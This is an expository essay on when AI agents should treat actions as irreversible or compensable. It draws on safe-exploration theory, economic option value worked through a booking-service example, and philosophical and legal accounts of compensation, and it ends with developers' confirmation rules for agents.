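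The period the cap covers also makes a large difference. If an agent has a 98 per cent chance of being able to return in each of 1,000 independent trials, its chance of being able to return in all of them is about 2 in a billion. Turchetta and colleagues note that guaranteeing safety over many steps makes an agent very cautious, so their own test, like Moldovan and Abbeel's, limited the risk at each step instead.

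A single probability cap also treats all irreversible errors alike, whether the agent deletes one holiday photo or a hospital's records. Separate caps for different degrees of harm would help, and a minor irreversible loss could count against the cost budget instead, at a value its owner accepts. Whether a loss falls under a probability cap or the cost budget would then depend on whether later gains can make up for it, which is slightly different from whether the agent can reverse it.

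The theory of cost caps is more developed for environments without traps. *Learning Weakly Communicating Average-Reward CMDPs* (2026) proves its results for agents that can always recover from a mistake in the long run, and leaves open whether a central step of the argument holds in other environments. Liaw and Plaut say in *Learning When Not to Learn* (2025) that a constrained Markov decision process can represent irreparable errors if it allows no violations, or almost none. Methods that keep violations this low usually start with a policy known to be safe.

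### Asking a mentor

An agent cannot safely learn which actions are fatal by trying them. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) instead let the agent ask a mentor to show it what the mentor would do in the current situation.

Let *μₜ* be the probability that the agent avoids a catastrophe, meaning any irreparable harm, in round *t*, if it has avoided one so far. Its chance of getting through *T* rounds is the product

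*μ₁* × *μ₂* × … × *μ_T*

Regret is the amount by which this product falls short of the mentor's. Standard learning theory instead adds up the results of the rounds and requires only that the average regret shrink towards zero. An agent can meet that standard and still keep making mistakes indefinitely, as long as they become rarer. In the 1,000-trial example, the average *μₜ* is 0.999, but the product is only 0.37. Plaut and colleagues require the total regret to approach zero as *T* grows.

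An agent that asks its mentor for help in a shrinking share of rounds provably cannot avoid catastrophe in general. In the worst case, it is almost certain to cause one in a long enough run, even if the mentor never would. The proof divides the possible situations into many groups, and advice about one group does not help with the others. The agent cannot ask about every group, so it keeps having to guess.

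Three further assumptions make the problem solvable:

- **Similar situations call for similar actions.** If the agent copies what the mentor did in another situation, the added risk is at most a constant *L* times the distance between the two situations.
- **The agent can recognise unfamiliar situations.** It can measure how far the present one is from those it has asked about.
- **The mentor's behaviour is learnable.** It belongs to a known class of policies that is simple enough for an agent to learn when no mistake is fatal.

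The agent learns to predict what the mentor would do. Before following a prediction, it checks whether the mentor has chosen the same action in a similar situation. If so, it usually goes ahead, and if not, it asks. It also occasionally asks at random to improve its predictions. Wrong predictions become rare, and each one carries little risk because the mentor chose the same action in a similar situation. As the number of rounds *T* grows, total regret shrinks roughly in proportion to *T*^(−1/(2*n*+1)), where *n* is the number of dimensions needed to describe a situation, and the share of rounds in which the agent asks falls towards zero.

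This first result concerns only the avoidance of catastrophe. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extended it to agents that also have to earn rewards and whose actions affect the situations they face later. The agent and the mentor start in the same state and then act separately, so if the agent falls into a trap that the mentor avoids, its regret grows in every later round. Some earlier work judged an agent only on how well it acted in the states it had reached, so an agent in a hopeless state could count as a success.

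The paper proves that an agent that is reliably good at avoiding catastrophe, in the sense of the first result, also earns nearly as much reward as its mentor. Both its total regret and its number of questions grow at most roughly in proportion to

*T*^((2*n*+1)/(2*n*+2))

Dividing the number of questions by *T* gives the share of rounds in which the agent asks for help, which falls as *T*^(−1/(2*n*+2)). The table ignores the constants in the bound, so it shows how fast this share falls, not how often a real agent would ask.

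| Rounds | Share with a question, *n* = 1 | Share with a question, *n* = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 per cent | 66 per cent |
| 100 million | 1 per cent | 43 per cent |
| 1 trillion | 0.1 per cent | 28 per cent |

To cut the share of questions to a tenth, a run has to be 10,000 times as long with one dimension and 10²² times as long with ten. An office agent's situation would take far more than ten numbers to describe, so the theorem shows that such learning is possible but not that it is practical. Plaut and colleagues say the algorithm is not ready for use, and suggest that a set of examples collected beforehand could greatly reduce the number of questions.

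The agent also needs a perfect way to recognise unfamiliar situations, which nobody has. Training may bring language-model agents closer. In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026), a model trained on 120 tasks became better at judging when to ask a person for missing information. A model trained only on database queries also improved on software engineering, and vice versa. However, these tests concerned gaps in the instructions, not the danger of an irreversible step.

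In the theorem, the agent learns only from the mentor's answers, which is an odd limitation for an agent whose mistakes are mostly repairable. If it books the wrong room and pays to change it, it learns nothing. Plaut and colleagues point out that people do learn from such mistakes, as when food poisoning makes somebody more careful with food.

### Learning without a mentor

Liaw and Plaut study an agent that has no mentor but can use experience of this kind. In each round it either follows a policy that works well in familiar situations or abstains, which earns 0. Following the policy earns at most 1 and can lose any amount, but the payoff changes only gradually as situations become less familiar.

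The agent acts only within a certain distance of the most familiar situation, where its mistakes may be "bad but not catastrophic", and abstains everywhere else. It divides this region into small cells and tries the policy in each. Once it learns from the results that the policy does harm in a cell, it stops acting there. Its average regret falls towards zero if the situations keep coming from the same source. The region grows slowly with the length of the run, since a longer run gives the agent more time to make up for a loss.

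Caution is necessary because an agent that always acts in the first round can have an infinite expected loss if very unfamiliar situations are common enough. But when every situation is far from familiar, the agent has no safe way to learn and can only abstain.

Language-model agents seem to benefit from a simple version of this option. *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself* (2025) gave agents explicit permission to quit a task that looked risky or unclear. On ToolEmu's simulated tool-use tasks, this made them considerably safer and only slightly less helpful.

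Liaw and Plaut acknowledge that every error in their model is reparable in some runs. A loss of 1,000 ruins a run of 1,000 rounds in which the agent can earn at most 1 per round, but over a million rounds the agent can earn it back. Their agent therefore faces very large but compensable errors, and the limit on its losses works like a cost cap that grows with the length of the job. By contrast, if the workshop agent deletes the only copy of the project's records, extra rounds will not restore them.

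## When is it better to wait than to take a step that is costly to reverse?

An agent can find out whether an action does harm by trying it, but sometimes it can learn this just by waiting. Economists have studied this choice since the 1970s, first for final decisions and later for decisions that people can reverse at a cost. Waiting can be better even if acting now is expected to do more good than harm, and a fairly small repair cost may be enough to make it so. This is true only if the agent expects to know more later and will still be able to act then.

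### Land that can be developed only once

Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, asked when an owner should develop natural land if nobody can restore it afterward. Claude Henry made a similar argument the same year in *Investment Decisions under Uncertainty*. Mäler (2002), in *Environment, Uncertainty, and Option Values*, presents the reasoning as a two-period decision. The owner can develop or preserve the land in each period, but land developed in the first period stays developed in the second.

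Suppose development is worth 10 in the first period and 40 in the second. Preservation is worth nothing in the first period and either 80 or 10 in the second, with equal probability.

| Choice in the first period | If the owner learns nothing more | If the owner learns the value of preservation before the second period |
|---|---|---|
| Develop | 50 | 50 |
| Preserve | 45 | 60 |

An owner who will learn nothing more should develop at once, because developing is worth 50 and preserving is worth 45 on average. If the owner will later learn how much preservation is worth, preserving for now is better. The owner can then leave the land alone if preservation is worth 80 and develop it, for a value of 40, if preservation is worth only 10. The average is (80 + 40) / 2 = 60. Developing at once is still worth 50, because the owner can no longer act on what they learn.

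Option value is the value of keeping a choice open until one knows more. Traeger (2014) compares two ways economists measure it in *On option values in environmental and resource economics*. Arrow and Fisher's "quasi-option value" is what the news is worth to an owner who preserves the land, here 60 − 45 = 15. Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck, in their 1994 book on investment, measure the net advantage of waiting, here 60 − 50 = 10, which is the figure an agent needs when deciding whether to wait. Fisher (1997) treats the two measures as equivalent in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, but they differ in this example because an owner who expected no news would develop at once.

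The case for waiting doesn't depend on a dislike of risk. Fisher points out that the calculation is in plain money, so it applies even to an owner who cares only about averages. A dislike of risk can even favour acting now. Developing at once brings 50 for certain, while waiting brings either 80 or 40, so a very cautious owner might develop at once. An older concept, also called option value, does depend on attitudes to risk and can be positive or negative.

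### Adding a price for going back

Most of an agent's decisions fall between these extremes, because it can reverse them at some cost. Suppose the workshop agent could move guest registration to a new booking service for the last two months before the event. The service would save the organiser 10 euros a month if it suits the guests, but cause 20 euros' worth of extra work a month if it doesn't. The agent thinks the probability that it suits them is 0.7. A review due in one month will show whether it does, whether or not the agent has switched. Switching back costs *k* euros.

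If the agent switches now and the service is good, the organiser gains 20 euros over the two months. If the service is bad, the organiser loses 20 euros in the first month. The agent then either pays *k* to switch back or accepts another loss of 20 euros, whichever costs less. Switching now is therefore worth

0.7 × 20 − 0.3 × (20 + min(*k*, 20)) = 8 − 0.3 × min(*k*, 20)

If the agent waits, it gains nothing in the first month and then switches only if the review is good. Waiting is worth 0.7 × 10 = 7 euros.

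| Cost of switching back | Value of switching now | Value of waiting | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.00 | 7.00 | Switch now |
| 3 | 7.10 | 7.00 | Switch now |
| 5 | 6.50 | 7.00 | Wait |
| 10 | 5.00 | 7.00 | Wait |
| 20 or more | 2.00 | 7.00 | Wait |

Switching now is better than waiting only if switching back costs less than about 3.30 euros. But even a switch that can't be reversed has an expected value of 2 euros, so an agent that took every step with a positive expected value would switch at once in every row.

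Switching a month early gains the agent an expected 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 1 euro, but adds an expected repair cost of 0.3 × *k*. Bernanke (1980), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment*, gives the general rule that an irreversible investment should be made only when waiting costs more than the information gained by waiting is worth. Here, waiting costs 1 euro, and the information is worth whatever the agent would otherwise expect to spend on repairs or lose in the second month.

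*Options, the Value of Capital, and Investment* (Abel, Dixit and colleagues, 1995) applies similar reasoning to a firm that buys equipment and may later resell it at a loss. Buying now gives the firm the right to resell, which makes buying more attractive. The firm also gives up the right to buy later, when it will know more, which makes buying now less attractive. For the booking service with *k* at 10 euros, a switch that the agent could never reverse is worth 2 euros, and the right to switch back adds 0.3 × (20 − 10) = 3 euros. The total of 5 euros is less than the 7-euro value of the right to wait.

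Irreversibility alone is therefore no reason to wait. If the booking service accepted new customers only today, the agent could not postpone the decision, and it should switch for the expected gain of 2 euros even if it could not switch back.

### Which repair cost counts?

The agent should use the cost of reversal on the day it learns of its mistake, when a free cancellation period may already have ended. Reversal can also be most expensive when it is needed. Abel and colleagues give the example of a steel plant, whose owner will want to sell when demand for steel is low and other steel firms will not pay much for it. Office furniture keeps more of its value because firms in other industries can use it. Similarly, if the booking service turns out to be bad, many customers may leave at once and overwhelm the staff who transfer their data. Suppose switching back normally costs 2 euros but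 would cost 12 in that case. An agent that used the normal cost would value switching now at 7.40 euros and go ahead. The correct value is 4.40, so it should wait.

The size of the possible loss matters less if the agent can switch back cheaply. When switching back costs 3 euros (*k* = 3), switching now has an expected value of 7.10 euros whether a bad service would cost 20 euros in the second month or 200, because the agent would switch back before then in either case. If the agent couldn't switch back, raising the second-month loss from 20 euros to 200 would turn an expected gain of 2 euros into an expected loss of 52.

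A larger possible gain in the second month doesn't affect the choice, because an agent that waited would receive it too. Bernanke called this the "bad news principle": when a decision can't be reversed, only possible bad news affects whether to go ahead now. Abel and colleagues extend the principle to decisions that can be reversed at a cost, and to cases where acting later costs more. In those cases, only the details of moderate news matter, because the firm would buy more after any very good news and sell after any very bad news.

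### The range of inaction

The cost of going back also affects when an agent should reverse a step it has already taken. Let *p* be the probability that the booking service is suitable, and suppose *k* is at most 20 euros. An agent that has not switched should do so now only if

*p* > (20 + *k*) / (30 + *k*)

Now suppose the agent has just switched when it reads a complaint that lowers *p*. If it switches back at once, it pays *k* for certain but avoids the risk of a bad first month, and it can still rejoin for free after a good review. It should switch back only if

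*p* < 20 / (30 + *k*)

| Cost of switching back | Switch if *p* is above | Switch back if *p* is below | Width of the range between |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.71 | 0.57 | 0.14 |
| 10 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 20 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.40 |

When *p* is between the two thresholds, the agent should keep the service it has. With *k* at 10 euros and *p* at 0.7, an agent using the old service should keep it, and an agent that has moved to the new one should stay there, even though both have the same evidence. If *k* rises above 20 euros, the upper threshold stays at 0.80, because the agent would no longer pay to switch back after a bad review. The lower threshold continues to fall and reaches zero at 40 euros, the most that a bad service could cost over the two months.

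Abel and Eberly found the same pattern in *Optimal Investment with Costly Reversibility* (1995) for a firm whose prospects keep changing. The firm buys equipment when the revenue from one more unit would rise above an upper limit, and sells equipment when that revenue would fall below a lower limit. If the firm could resell equipment at the full price, the two limits would be the same.

Their calculations suggest that even when the resale price is only slightly below the purchase price, the limits are closer to those for a final decision than to those for a free reversal. The effect is weaker in the booking example, presumably because the agent receives only one piece of news. A firm that responded to every change in its prospects would pay the price difference repeatedly, so it has more reason to wait. An agent that often revises its plans may be in a similar position. If it rebooked the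 speaker's travel after every small schedule change, the cancellation fees could soon exceed the benefits.

### When the agent is unsure whether it can go back

An agent may not know what reversing a step will cost, or whether it is possible. Mäler shows that the agent should then take a smaller step than it would if it were sure it could go back, and that the best step size falls as the chance of irreversibility rises.

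Even a small chance that a step can't be reversed can be enough to make waiting better. Suppose the agent believes that it can switch back for free, but with probability *π* the new service will not release the guests' data, which would make the switch final. Switching now is then worth 8 − 6*π* euros, so waiting is better if *π* is more than about 17 per cent. If a successful reversal costs 3 euros, waiting is better once *π* exceeds about 2 per cent. The methods that agents use to tell whether a step is reversible often have higher error rates than that. When the gain from acting early is this small, an agent should confirm that it can reverse the step before relying on reversal.

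### When waiting teaches nothing

This assumes that the review will appear whether or not the agent switches. The OECD makes the same assumption in its account of quasi-option value. Quasi-option value requires an opportunity to learn more, as well as uncertainty and irreversibility.

Suppose there is no review, and the agent can find out whether the service is suitable only by using it. If it waits a month, it will know no more than before, and switching then is worth 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 1 euro. Switching now is worth at least 2 euros, even if the decision is final, so the agent has no reason to wait, although the switch is no easier to reverse. It might have a reason to wait if it could ask somebody who has used the service.

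A small trial may be better than waiting or switching completely. Suppose the agent moves a tenth of the registrations to the new service for the first month, then moves the rest if the trial goes well. All gains, losses and repair costs in the trial are a tenth of what they would be in a full switch.

| Choice, if only use reveals the truth | Value if *k* is 10 euros | Value if the switch is final |
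|---|---|---|
| Wait a month, then switch | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Switch completely now | 5.00 | 2.00 |
| Switch a tenth now, the rest if it goes well | 6.80 | 6.50 |

The trial is worth nearly as much as a free review. It risks very little, so reversibility matters much less. But the agent has to wait for the result before taking the next step. If it sent a new invitation to the 200 guests in ten batches a minute apart, nobody would have time to point out a mistake, and the ten small steps would be as risky as one large one. A trial can also miss problems that appear only at full size, such as a booking service that fails when all the guests use it at once.

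The original argument about land concerned an all-or-nothing choice. Mäler shows that when the agent can choose the size of the first step, and restoration costs a fixed amount per unit, the prospect of better information can favour either a smaller or a larger step. Suppose the workshop agent has to order chairs a week before it knows how many guests will come. If the supplier takes back surplus chairs for a small fee but charges a lot for late orders, the agent should order plenty now and return any extras later.

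Economists still disagree about how often information favours a smaller step. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* argues that it does so in more cases than most of them recognise. The paper identifies an exception when people are very reluctant to accept less benefit in one period for more in another.

### Delay can be irreversible too

Waiting also has lasting effects. Sunstein (2008), in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, observes that any loss is irreversible in a sense, because time runs in one direction. If the agent waits a month and the booking service turns out to be good, the organiser can never recover the 10 euros the service would have saved that month. The agent should therefore compare what could be lost by acting and by waiting before assuming that acting is irreversible and waiting is safe.

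The forum post *Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments* describes two drawbacks of delay: total benefits often shrink gradually, and the opportunity to act may disappear. In the booking example, the agent already loses the first month's benefits by waiting. If the service might also stop accepting new customers before the review comes out, waiting is worth 7 euros multiplied by the probability that the offer remains open.

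| Cost of switching back | Switch now if the chance of losing the offer is above |
|---|---|
| 5 | 7 per cent |
| 10 | 29 per cent |
| 20 or more | 71 per cent |

A higher price later has a similar effect. If joining after the review costs an extra *h* euros, waiting is worth 0.7 × (10 − *h*), for *h* up to 10. An extra charge of about 7.20 euros would make switching now the better choice, even if the agent could never switch back.

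The irreversibility of an action is not enough reason to wait if waiting is also irreversible. In climate policy, both can be. Greenhouse gases accumulate while a government waits, but if it acts early, it may spend money on equipment that has no other use. Mäler reports that economists have used uncertainty about future damage to argue both for larger cuts in emissions and for smaller ones.

An agent can sometimes pay to keep its choice open. If the booking service were about to close to new customers, the agent might reserve a place for a small fee and decide after the review. With *k* at 10 euros, the reservation is worth up to 2 euros, the difference between waiting with a guaranteed place and switching now. If the switch were final, the reservation would be worth up to 5 euros. The free hold on the workshop room also keeps the agent's choice open.

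## Which harms does compensation make good?

An action is compensable only if someone finds the repaired state acceptable. Putting a price on reversing an action, as the booking example did, assumes that payment is enough to make it so. Zhai and colleagues leave that judgement to the agent's user, but philosophers and lawyers have long asked who should make it, and by what standard. Their answers suggest that payment works well for losses that money can replace, but does much less for irreplaceable losses, for wrongs the payer could have avoided by asking first, and for people the payment never reaches.

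### The same goals or different ones

Goodin (1989), in *Theories of Compensation*, distinguishes compensation from restitution, which gives the lost object itself back to its owner. Compensation provides something else instead, and it comes in two kinds:

- **Means-replacing compensation** gives people another way to pursue the same goals. An artificial leg helps someone who has lost a leg to walk, and a sighted assistant can read to someone who has gone blind.
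- **Ends-displacing compensation** helps people pursue different goals, so that they are as satisfied overall as they were before. Goodin's example is a Mediterranean cruise for somebody who has been bereaved.

The same sum of money can replace what someone lost or only give them something different. If a guest buys a 40-euro train ticket for the wrong day, 40 euros will buy another, but if the guest also missed a sister's birthday, the money can only buy some other pleasure. Goodin thinks this explains why people are fairly comfortable with compensation at market value, more because the owner can buy another object like the lost one than because the market sets a price.

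Public compensation schemes mostly try to replace lost means. Goodin cites an Oxford survey from the late 1970s of 18 kinds of financial support for ill or injured people in Britain. Only four or five paid anything for pain or lost faculties, and those payments were usually small. He adds that monogamous societies do not let a blind man marry two wives, even if that would make him happier overall.

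Many economists would see no reason for this preference. They describe a person's tastes with indifference curves, each joining combinations of goods the person likes equally. They consider compensation complete once it returns the person to the original curve, at whatever point is cheapest. Goodin replies that a traveller can be indifferent between two roads because they lead to the same city, or because they lead to two equally amusing cities. Closing one road hardly matters in the first case, but in the second it changes where the traveller goes.

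He argues that forcing such a change on people is wrong because it disrupts the projects that give their lives unity and because it overrides their own choice of goals. If somebody sells your house without asking, you have a complaint even if the price was excellent and you would have accepted it.

Irreplaceable losses also create a gap between what people would pay to prevent a harm and what they would want as compensation. In an example Goodin takes from the economist Richard Zeckhauser, a woman would pay 5,000 dollars for treatment that cuts her risk of breast cancer from 10 to 5 per cent. This implies that she values a healthy breast at 5,000 / 0.05 = 100,000 dollars. Yet she might sensibly insure only her medical expenses, because an insurance payment would not restore the breast. A side-effect penalty based on typical payouts would therefore be too small for irreplaceable losses.

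Goodin still thinks victims should receive ends-displacing compensation when nothing better is available. He denies only that it can justify a policy that would otherwise be wrong. When a British commission was choosing a site for a third London airport, it asked residents what sum would compensate them for moving, and 8 per cent said no sum would. Goodin accepts that the airport might be worth building anyway, but he thinks these residents would still have grounds for complaint.

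### Why not allow any harm, as long as someone pays?

*Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (Nozick, 1974) defines full compensation as whatever leaves the victim no worse off than if the harmful act had not happened. The payer owes only what a reasonably prudent victim would have lost, so a guest who read the correction and still travelled on the wrong day would have a weak claim. But if victims end up no worse off, why should the law forbid any harmful act instead of requiring payment?

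One answer is that people who do harm are not always caught. Suppose someone gains 300 euros from a harmful act and has a one-in-four chance of being caught and paying 400 euros in compensation and costs. The expected payment is only 100 euros, so the act is still worthwhile for them. Extra penalties could correct this, but Nozick has other objections that apply even if everyone who does harm pays compensation.

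His next objection is about who gains from the exchange. Suppose you would pay up to 500 euros to use my garden for a party, and I would accept 100 or more. If you ask me first, we will agree on a price in between. If you use the garden without asking and then pay full compensation, I get 100 euros and you keep the other 400 euros of benefit. Full compensation therefore always gives the victim the lowest price they would have accepted.

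The law could instead set compensation at the price the two of us would have agreed on. Nozick calls this "market compensation", but he thinks the only way to discover that price accurately is to negotiate it. The price is especially hard to estimate afterwards when the harm involved fear, because fear looks different in hindsight.

Nozick's best-known argument is also about fear. If you hear that a neighbour broke an arm and received 2,000 dollars, you may think the neighbour lucky. But if a stranger announces that he may break your arm next month and will pay you 2,000 dollars if he does, you will probably spend the month in dread. The stranger could compensate his victims for their fear as well as their injuries. But a system that allowed such attacks would also frighten people who were never attacked, and no particular attacker would owe them anything.

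This argument does not cover every harm. Nozick says he would not spend a month in fear if he knew someone might take his car and fully compensate him afterwards. He also accepts that getting consent is sometimes impossible or very expensive, for example when the harm is accidental or nobody can tell in advance who the victim will be. In such cases, he would permit some acts that do not cause fear, provided their benefits are large enough and the victims are compensated. He admits he has no precise rule for how large the benefits must be.

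### Consent rules and payment rules

Legal systems already use both approaches. Calabresi and Melamed (1972), in *Property Rules, Liability Rules, and Inalienability*, describe three ways of protecting a right:

- **Property rule:** anyone who wants the right must buy it from the holder, at a price the holder accepts.
- **Liability rule:** anyone may take or destroy the right by paying a value that a court or other public body sets.
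- **Inalienability:** the holder may not sell the right, even willingly.

All three can protect the same house. A private buyer needs the owner's consent, the government can take the house for a public project if it pays, and a sale the owner makes while drunk is invalid.

Calabresi and Melamed illustrate the case for a payment rule with a tract of land called Guidacres. Its 1,000 owners each value their plot at 8,000 dollars, or 8 million in total. A neighbouring town wants the land for a park worth 100 dollars to each of the town's 100,000 residents, or 10 million in total. Everyone could gain from a sale. But if the owners each hold out for 10,500 dollars, the total price rises to 10.5 million and the town gets no park. A public body can solve this problem by setting the price itself, although that price may be too low for an owner who is sentimentally attached to a plot.

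Accidents need a payment rule for a similar reason, since a driver cannot negotiate in advance with everyone the car might hit. But a thief knows what he will take and from whom, so he could have made an offer. Calabresi and Melamed explain why the law doesn't charge him only the value of the stolen goods. His willingness to pay an official estimate does not show that he values the goods more than their owner does. If payment were always enough, anyone could turn a consent rule into a payment rule, so the law adds a punishment to the price.

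Paying afterwards is therefore enough if the workshop organiser scratches a table by accident, but not if the organiser takes the venue's projector and leaves money for it on the desk. Both losses are equally replaceable, but the organiser could easily have asked before taking the projector.

### When a court will not wait

Courts normally order payment after a harm has occurred. They can also issue an injunction, which forbids or requires an act, and can do so provisionally before deciding who is right. To get a provisional injunction, a party generally has to show a risk of irreparable harm. According to *Irreparability as Irreversibility* (Sunstein, 2017), a loss can be irreparable because nothing will restore the earlier situation, the available remedy is not enough, or outsiders can never know whether it is enough. The last of these is Nozick's problem of finding the right price.

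A court's own mistake can cause a loss of this kind, so judges also consider what the other side would lose if they wrongly granted the order. *Irreparable Benefits* (2007) argues that they should consider irreversible gains as well. For example, a company that wrongly escapes an injunction might win customers from a rival and keep them after losing the case. Compensating the rival for its measurable losses would not take that advantage away. Brooks (2023) proposes that courts also weigh the option value of a provisional order, since they can reconsider it later.

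The test's usefulness depends on how irreparable harm is defined. *The Regrettable Rebirth of "Irreparable Harm to the Government"* (Yaradi, 2026) criticises the idea that the American government suffers irreparable harm whenever a district court blocks one of its actions. The Supreme Court first proposed this idea in 2012 and expanded it in *Trump v. CASA* in June 2025. If every blocked policy counts as irreparable harm, the test cannot separate the government's serious losses from its minor ones.

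Sunstein distinguishes two meanings of irreversible harm. In the first, an action is irreversible because it removes options that might turn out to be valuable. In the second, it is irreversible because it destroys something unique that has no substitute. He thinks the first meaning fits climate change best and the second fits species extinction.

An action can be irreversible in one sense but not the other. A two-year contract with no right to cancel removes options, but the loss may be purely financial. Burning a dead relative's letters may not affect any future decision, but nothing can replace them. Waiting for information helps in both cases, since the owner of the letters may learn how much they mean to the family. Once the letters are burned, though, a payment can only give the family a different kind of satisfaction.

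### Can helping one person cancel a harm to another?

So far, the payment has gone to the person who suffered the loss. Carbon offsetting is different. Someone who flies pays to have greenhouse gases removed from the atmosphere, or to prevent emissions elsewhere, and the people who benefit may not be the people whom the flight would have harmed. (An agent that offsets its own effects to lower an impact penalty is doing something else, since it need not benefit anyone.)

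Baras argues in *Carbon Offsetting* (2022) that the net result of emitting and offsetting is never equivalent to that of not emitting, and that the net result isn't the only thing that matters morally. If offsetting were as good as not emitting, an average American could emit more than 14 tonnes of carbon dioxide a year with a clear conscience by paying about 210 dollars. Baras rejects that conclusion, but he still thinks people should offset whatever they do emit.

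In *Do we impose undue risk when we emit and offset?*, Barry and Cullity defend some forms of offsetting. They distinguish acts that may change who suffers a harm from acts that make somebody's prospects worse. In *Another Shake of the Bag*, they discuss a lottery in which a bag holds 1,000 numbered balls, one for each person in a village, and the person whose ball is drawn will suffer a loss. Shaking the bag before the draw will probably change who the victim is, but everyone's chance of being the victim is still one in a thousand, so the shake doesn't impose a risk on anyone. They argue that emitting a tonne of gas and offsetting it can likewise change who is harmed without making anyone's prospects worse.

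Orri Stefansson objects that the people the emissions might harm are not necessarily those the offset might help. How serious this is depends partly on the offsetting method. Berkey (2024) explains in *When Is It Permissible to Impose and Offset Risks?* that Barry and Cullity think removing gas from the atmosphere will often make the emission permissible, while preventing somebody else's emissions typically will not. Berkey doubts that the distinction matters so much. Mintz-Woo (2024) adds in *Carbon Offsets and Concerns About Shifting Harms* that a delay between the emission and the offset can increase the overall risk.

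The lottery argument works only before the draw. Once someone has suffered the loss, improving somebody else's prospects does not make up for it. If one guest has lost 40 euros on a train ticket, giving 40 euros to another guest leaves the first 40 euros short.

Helping other people might be a better use of money than compensating those we have wronged. In *Offsetting Risks to the Unjustly Advantaged*, Berkey considers someone who has wrongly imposed a risk on neighbours who are unjustly well off. He thinks she may do better to spend her limited resources on saving lives from malaria than on compensating them. But he accepts that she has a special reason to remedy the wrong she did, and claims only that other reasons can outweigh it. *Why I Should Still Offset Rather Than Do More Good*, however, argues that if an offset meets even some of the duties we owe to specific people, we have a stronger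 reason to buy it than to give to a more effective charity.

### Does full payment leave anything owing?

In *Compensation as Moral Repair and as Moral Justification for Risks*, Hayenhjelm separates the harm from the wrong with an example in which Olsson steals Anderson's bicycle and later gives him an equally good one. The new bicycle makes up for the loss, just as it would if Anderson had lost his bicycle some other way, but it doesn't make up for the theft itself. If it did, a bully could in effect buy permission to keep mistreating the same person by paying each time.

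The philosopher Gerald Gaus argues in Chapman's collection *Compensatory Justice* (1991) that payment can repair a harm but never right a wrong, because a wrong shows disrespect for the victim. The collection also discusses Joel Feinberg's example of a backpacker who breaks into a cabin to survive. Loren Lomasky argues that the backpacker acted rightly but still owes the owner compensation. On Gaus's view, payment can settle the matter if the break-in was justified, but if someone had broken in for fun and done the same damage, the same payment would not right the wrong.

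Many philosophers think that payment has to be accompanied by an apology. Hayenhjelm agrees that a wrong calls for an expression of regret, but argues that the payment itself can express it. Whether it does depends on the circumstances. Pino-Emhart (2020) describes Barbara, who sends her friend Alfred a box of chocolates to apologise after an incident. Because they know each other, the gift shows that she cares about his feelings. Between strangers, a similar gift might seem dismissive. An automatic refund with no explanation replaces the money but expresses very little.

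Those who define compensation by indifference can reply that if Anderson still feels wronged after receiving the new bicycle, he is not indifferent between what happened and never having been robbed, so he has not yet been fully compensated. Hayenhjelm notes that this lets Nozick partly escape the objection. An apology then counts as part of the compensation. Anderson might accept a bicycle and an apology, or a bicycle and 200 euros. If he would not accept any package, the theft is not compensable.

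This reply is consistent, but it makes it true by definition that full compensation leaves nothing owed. Under it, the person who pays also can't know beforehand what will be enough. As Hayenhjelm points out, judging indifference means comparing two situations when only one can happen, and guessing the victim's answer can't replace asking. Even a sincere answer can mislead, since people who suffer repeated wrongs may come to doubt their own worth and accept less.

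The two sides may also want different things from compensation. In *Instrumental Theories of Compensation*, Craswell (2003) contrasts economists, who defend compensation because it promotes efficiency, with theorists of corrective justice, who hold that a wrongdoer owes it to the person wronged. The size of the payment matters most if the aim is to make people take proper care, but putting things right with Anderson also depends on who pays him and why.

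### When other people bear the lasting effects

Zhai and colleagues let the user judge what is acceptable, which is reasonable when the user bears the loss. The workshop organiser can accept losing 60 euros on the speaker's ticket, but has no right to accept a loss on behalf of a guest or another customer of the venue.

| Who bears the loss | What they lose | What the organiser can offer | Does it compensate them? |
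|---|---|---|---|
| The organiser | 60 euros on the returned ticket | Not needed | The organiser can simply accept the loss |
| A guest with a train ticket for the wrong day | A 40-euro fare | 40 euros | Yes, if it arrives in time to buy another ticket |
| A guest who missed a family birthday | The celebration | A gift and an apology | Only with a different satisfaction |
| A guest whose medical details went to everyone | Privacy | Money and an apology | Only the guest can say, and the privacy is gone |
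| A customer the venue turned away | A room for another event | Nothing, because the organiser does not know who it is | No |

Goodin argues in his chapter of Chapman's collection that compensation should let people carry on with the plans they had already made, so its timing matters. He concludes that it has to be complete, swift and certain. If the guest's fare is refunded only after the workshop, the guest may already have missed it for lack of the money.

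A single label would hide these differences, so it would be better to classify the action separately for each group it affects. The same email can be compensable for the organiser and irreversible for one guest. If the organiser made a donation on behalf of the customer whom the venue turned away, that would be an offset, and the customer would still have no room.

Requiring everyone's agreement would go too far, because any one of the 200 guests could refuse a reasonable offer, like an owner in Guidacres holding out for more, and almost no action would count as compensable. A standard payment is fair enough for losses like the train fare, which are small and replaceable, which nobody dreads, and which the organiser could not have discussed with each person beforehand. The medical details do not meet those conditions, because the guest may well dread their release, and the organiser knew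 whose they were and could have asked.

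## When should an agent ask a person before acting?

An agent can often avoid having to compensate for an action by asking its user first, since the user may notice a mistake such as a wrong date. But every question takes up the user's time, and people who receive many questions start approving them without reading. An agent should therefore ask when the harm a question is likely to prevent outweighs the interruption. Developers' current rules mostly depend on the type of action instead, and they rarely separate compensable actions from irreversible ones.

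### What agents have to confirm

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) describes how the company wants its models to behave. It states that before a large task, the agent and its user should agree on a scope, which covers what the agent may do, which side effects are acceptable and when it must stop and ask. In one example, a user wants a business trip to London, and the agent proposes a $4,000 budget and a 24-hour deadline before booking anything.

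Within that scope, the agent should minimise side effects, "especially irreversible ones". It should also prefer changes it can easily reverse itself to changes the user would have to reverse, so the rule partly accounts for how hard a change is to undo and who has to undo it. If a user asks the agent to delete old promotional emails, OpenAI recommends that it offer to archive them instead. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) do not mention these rules among the document's August 2026 changes.

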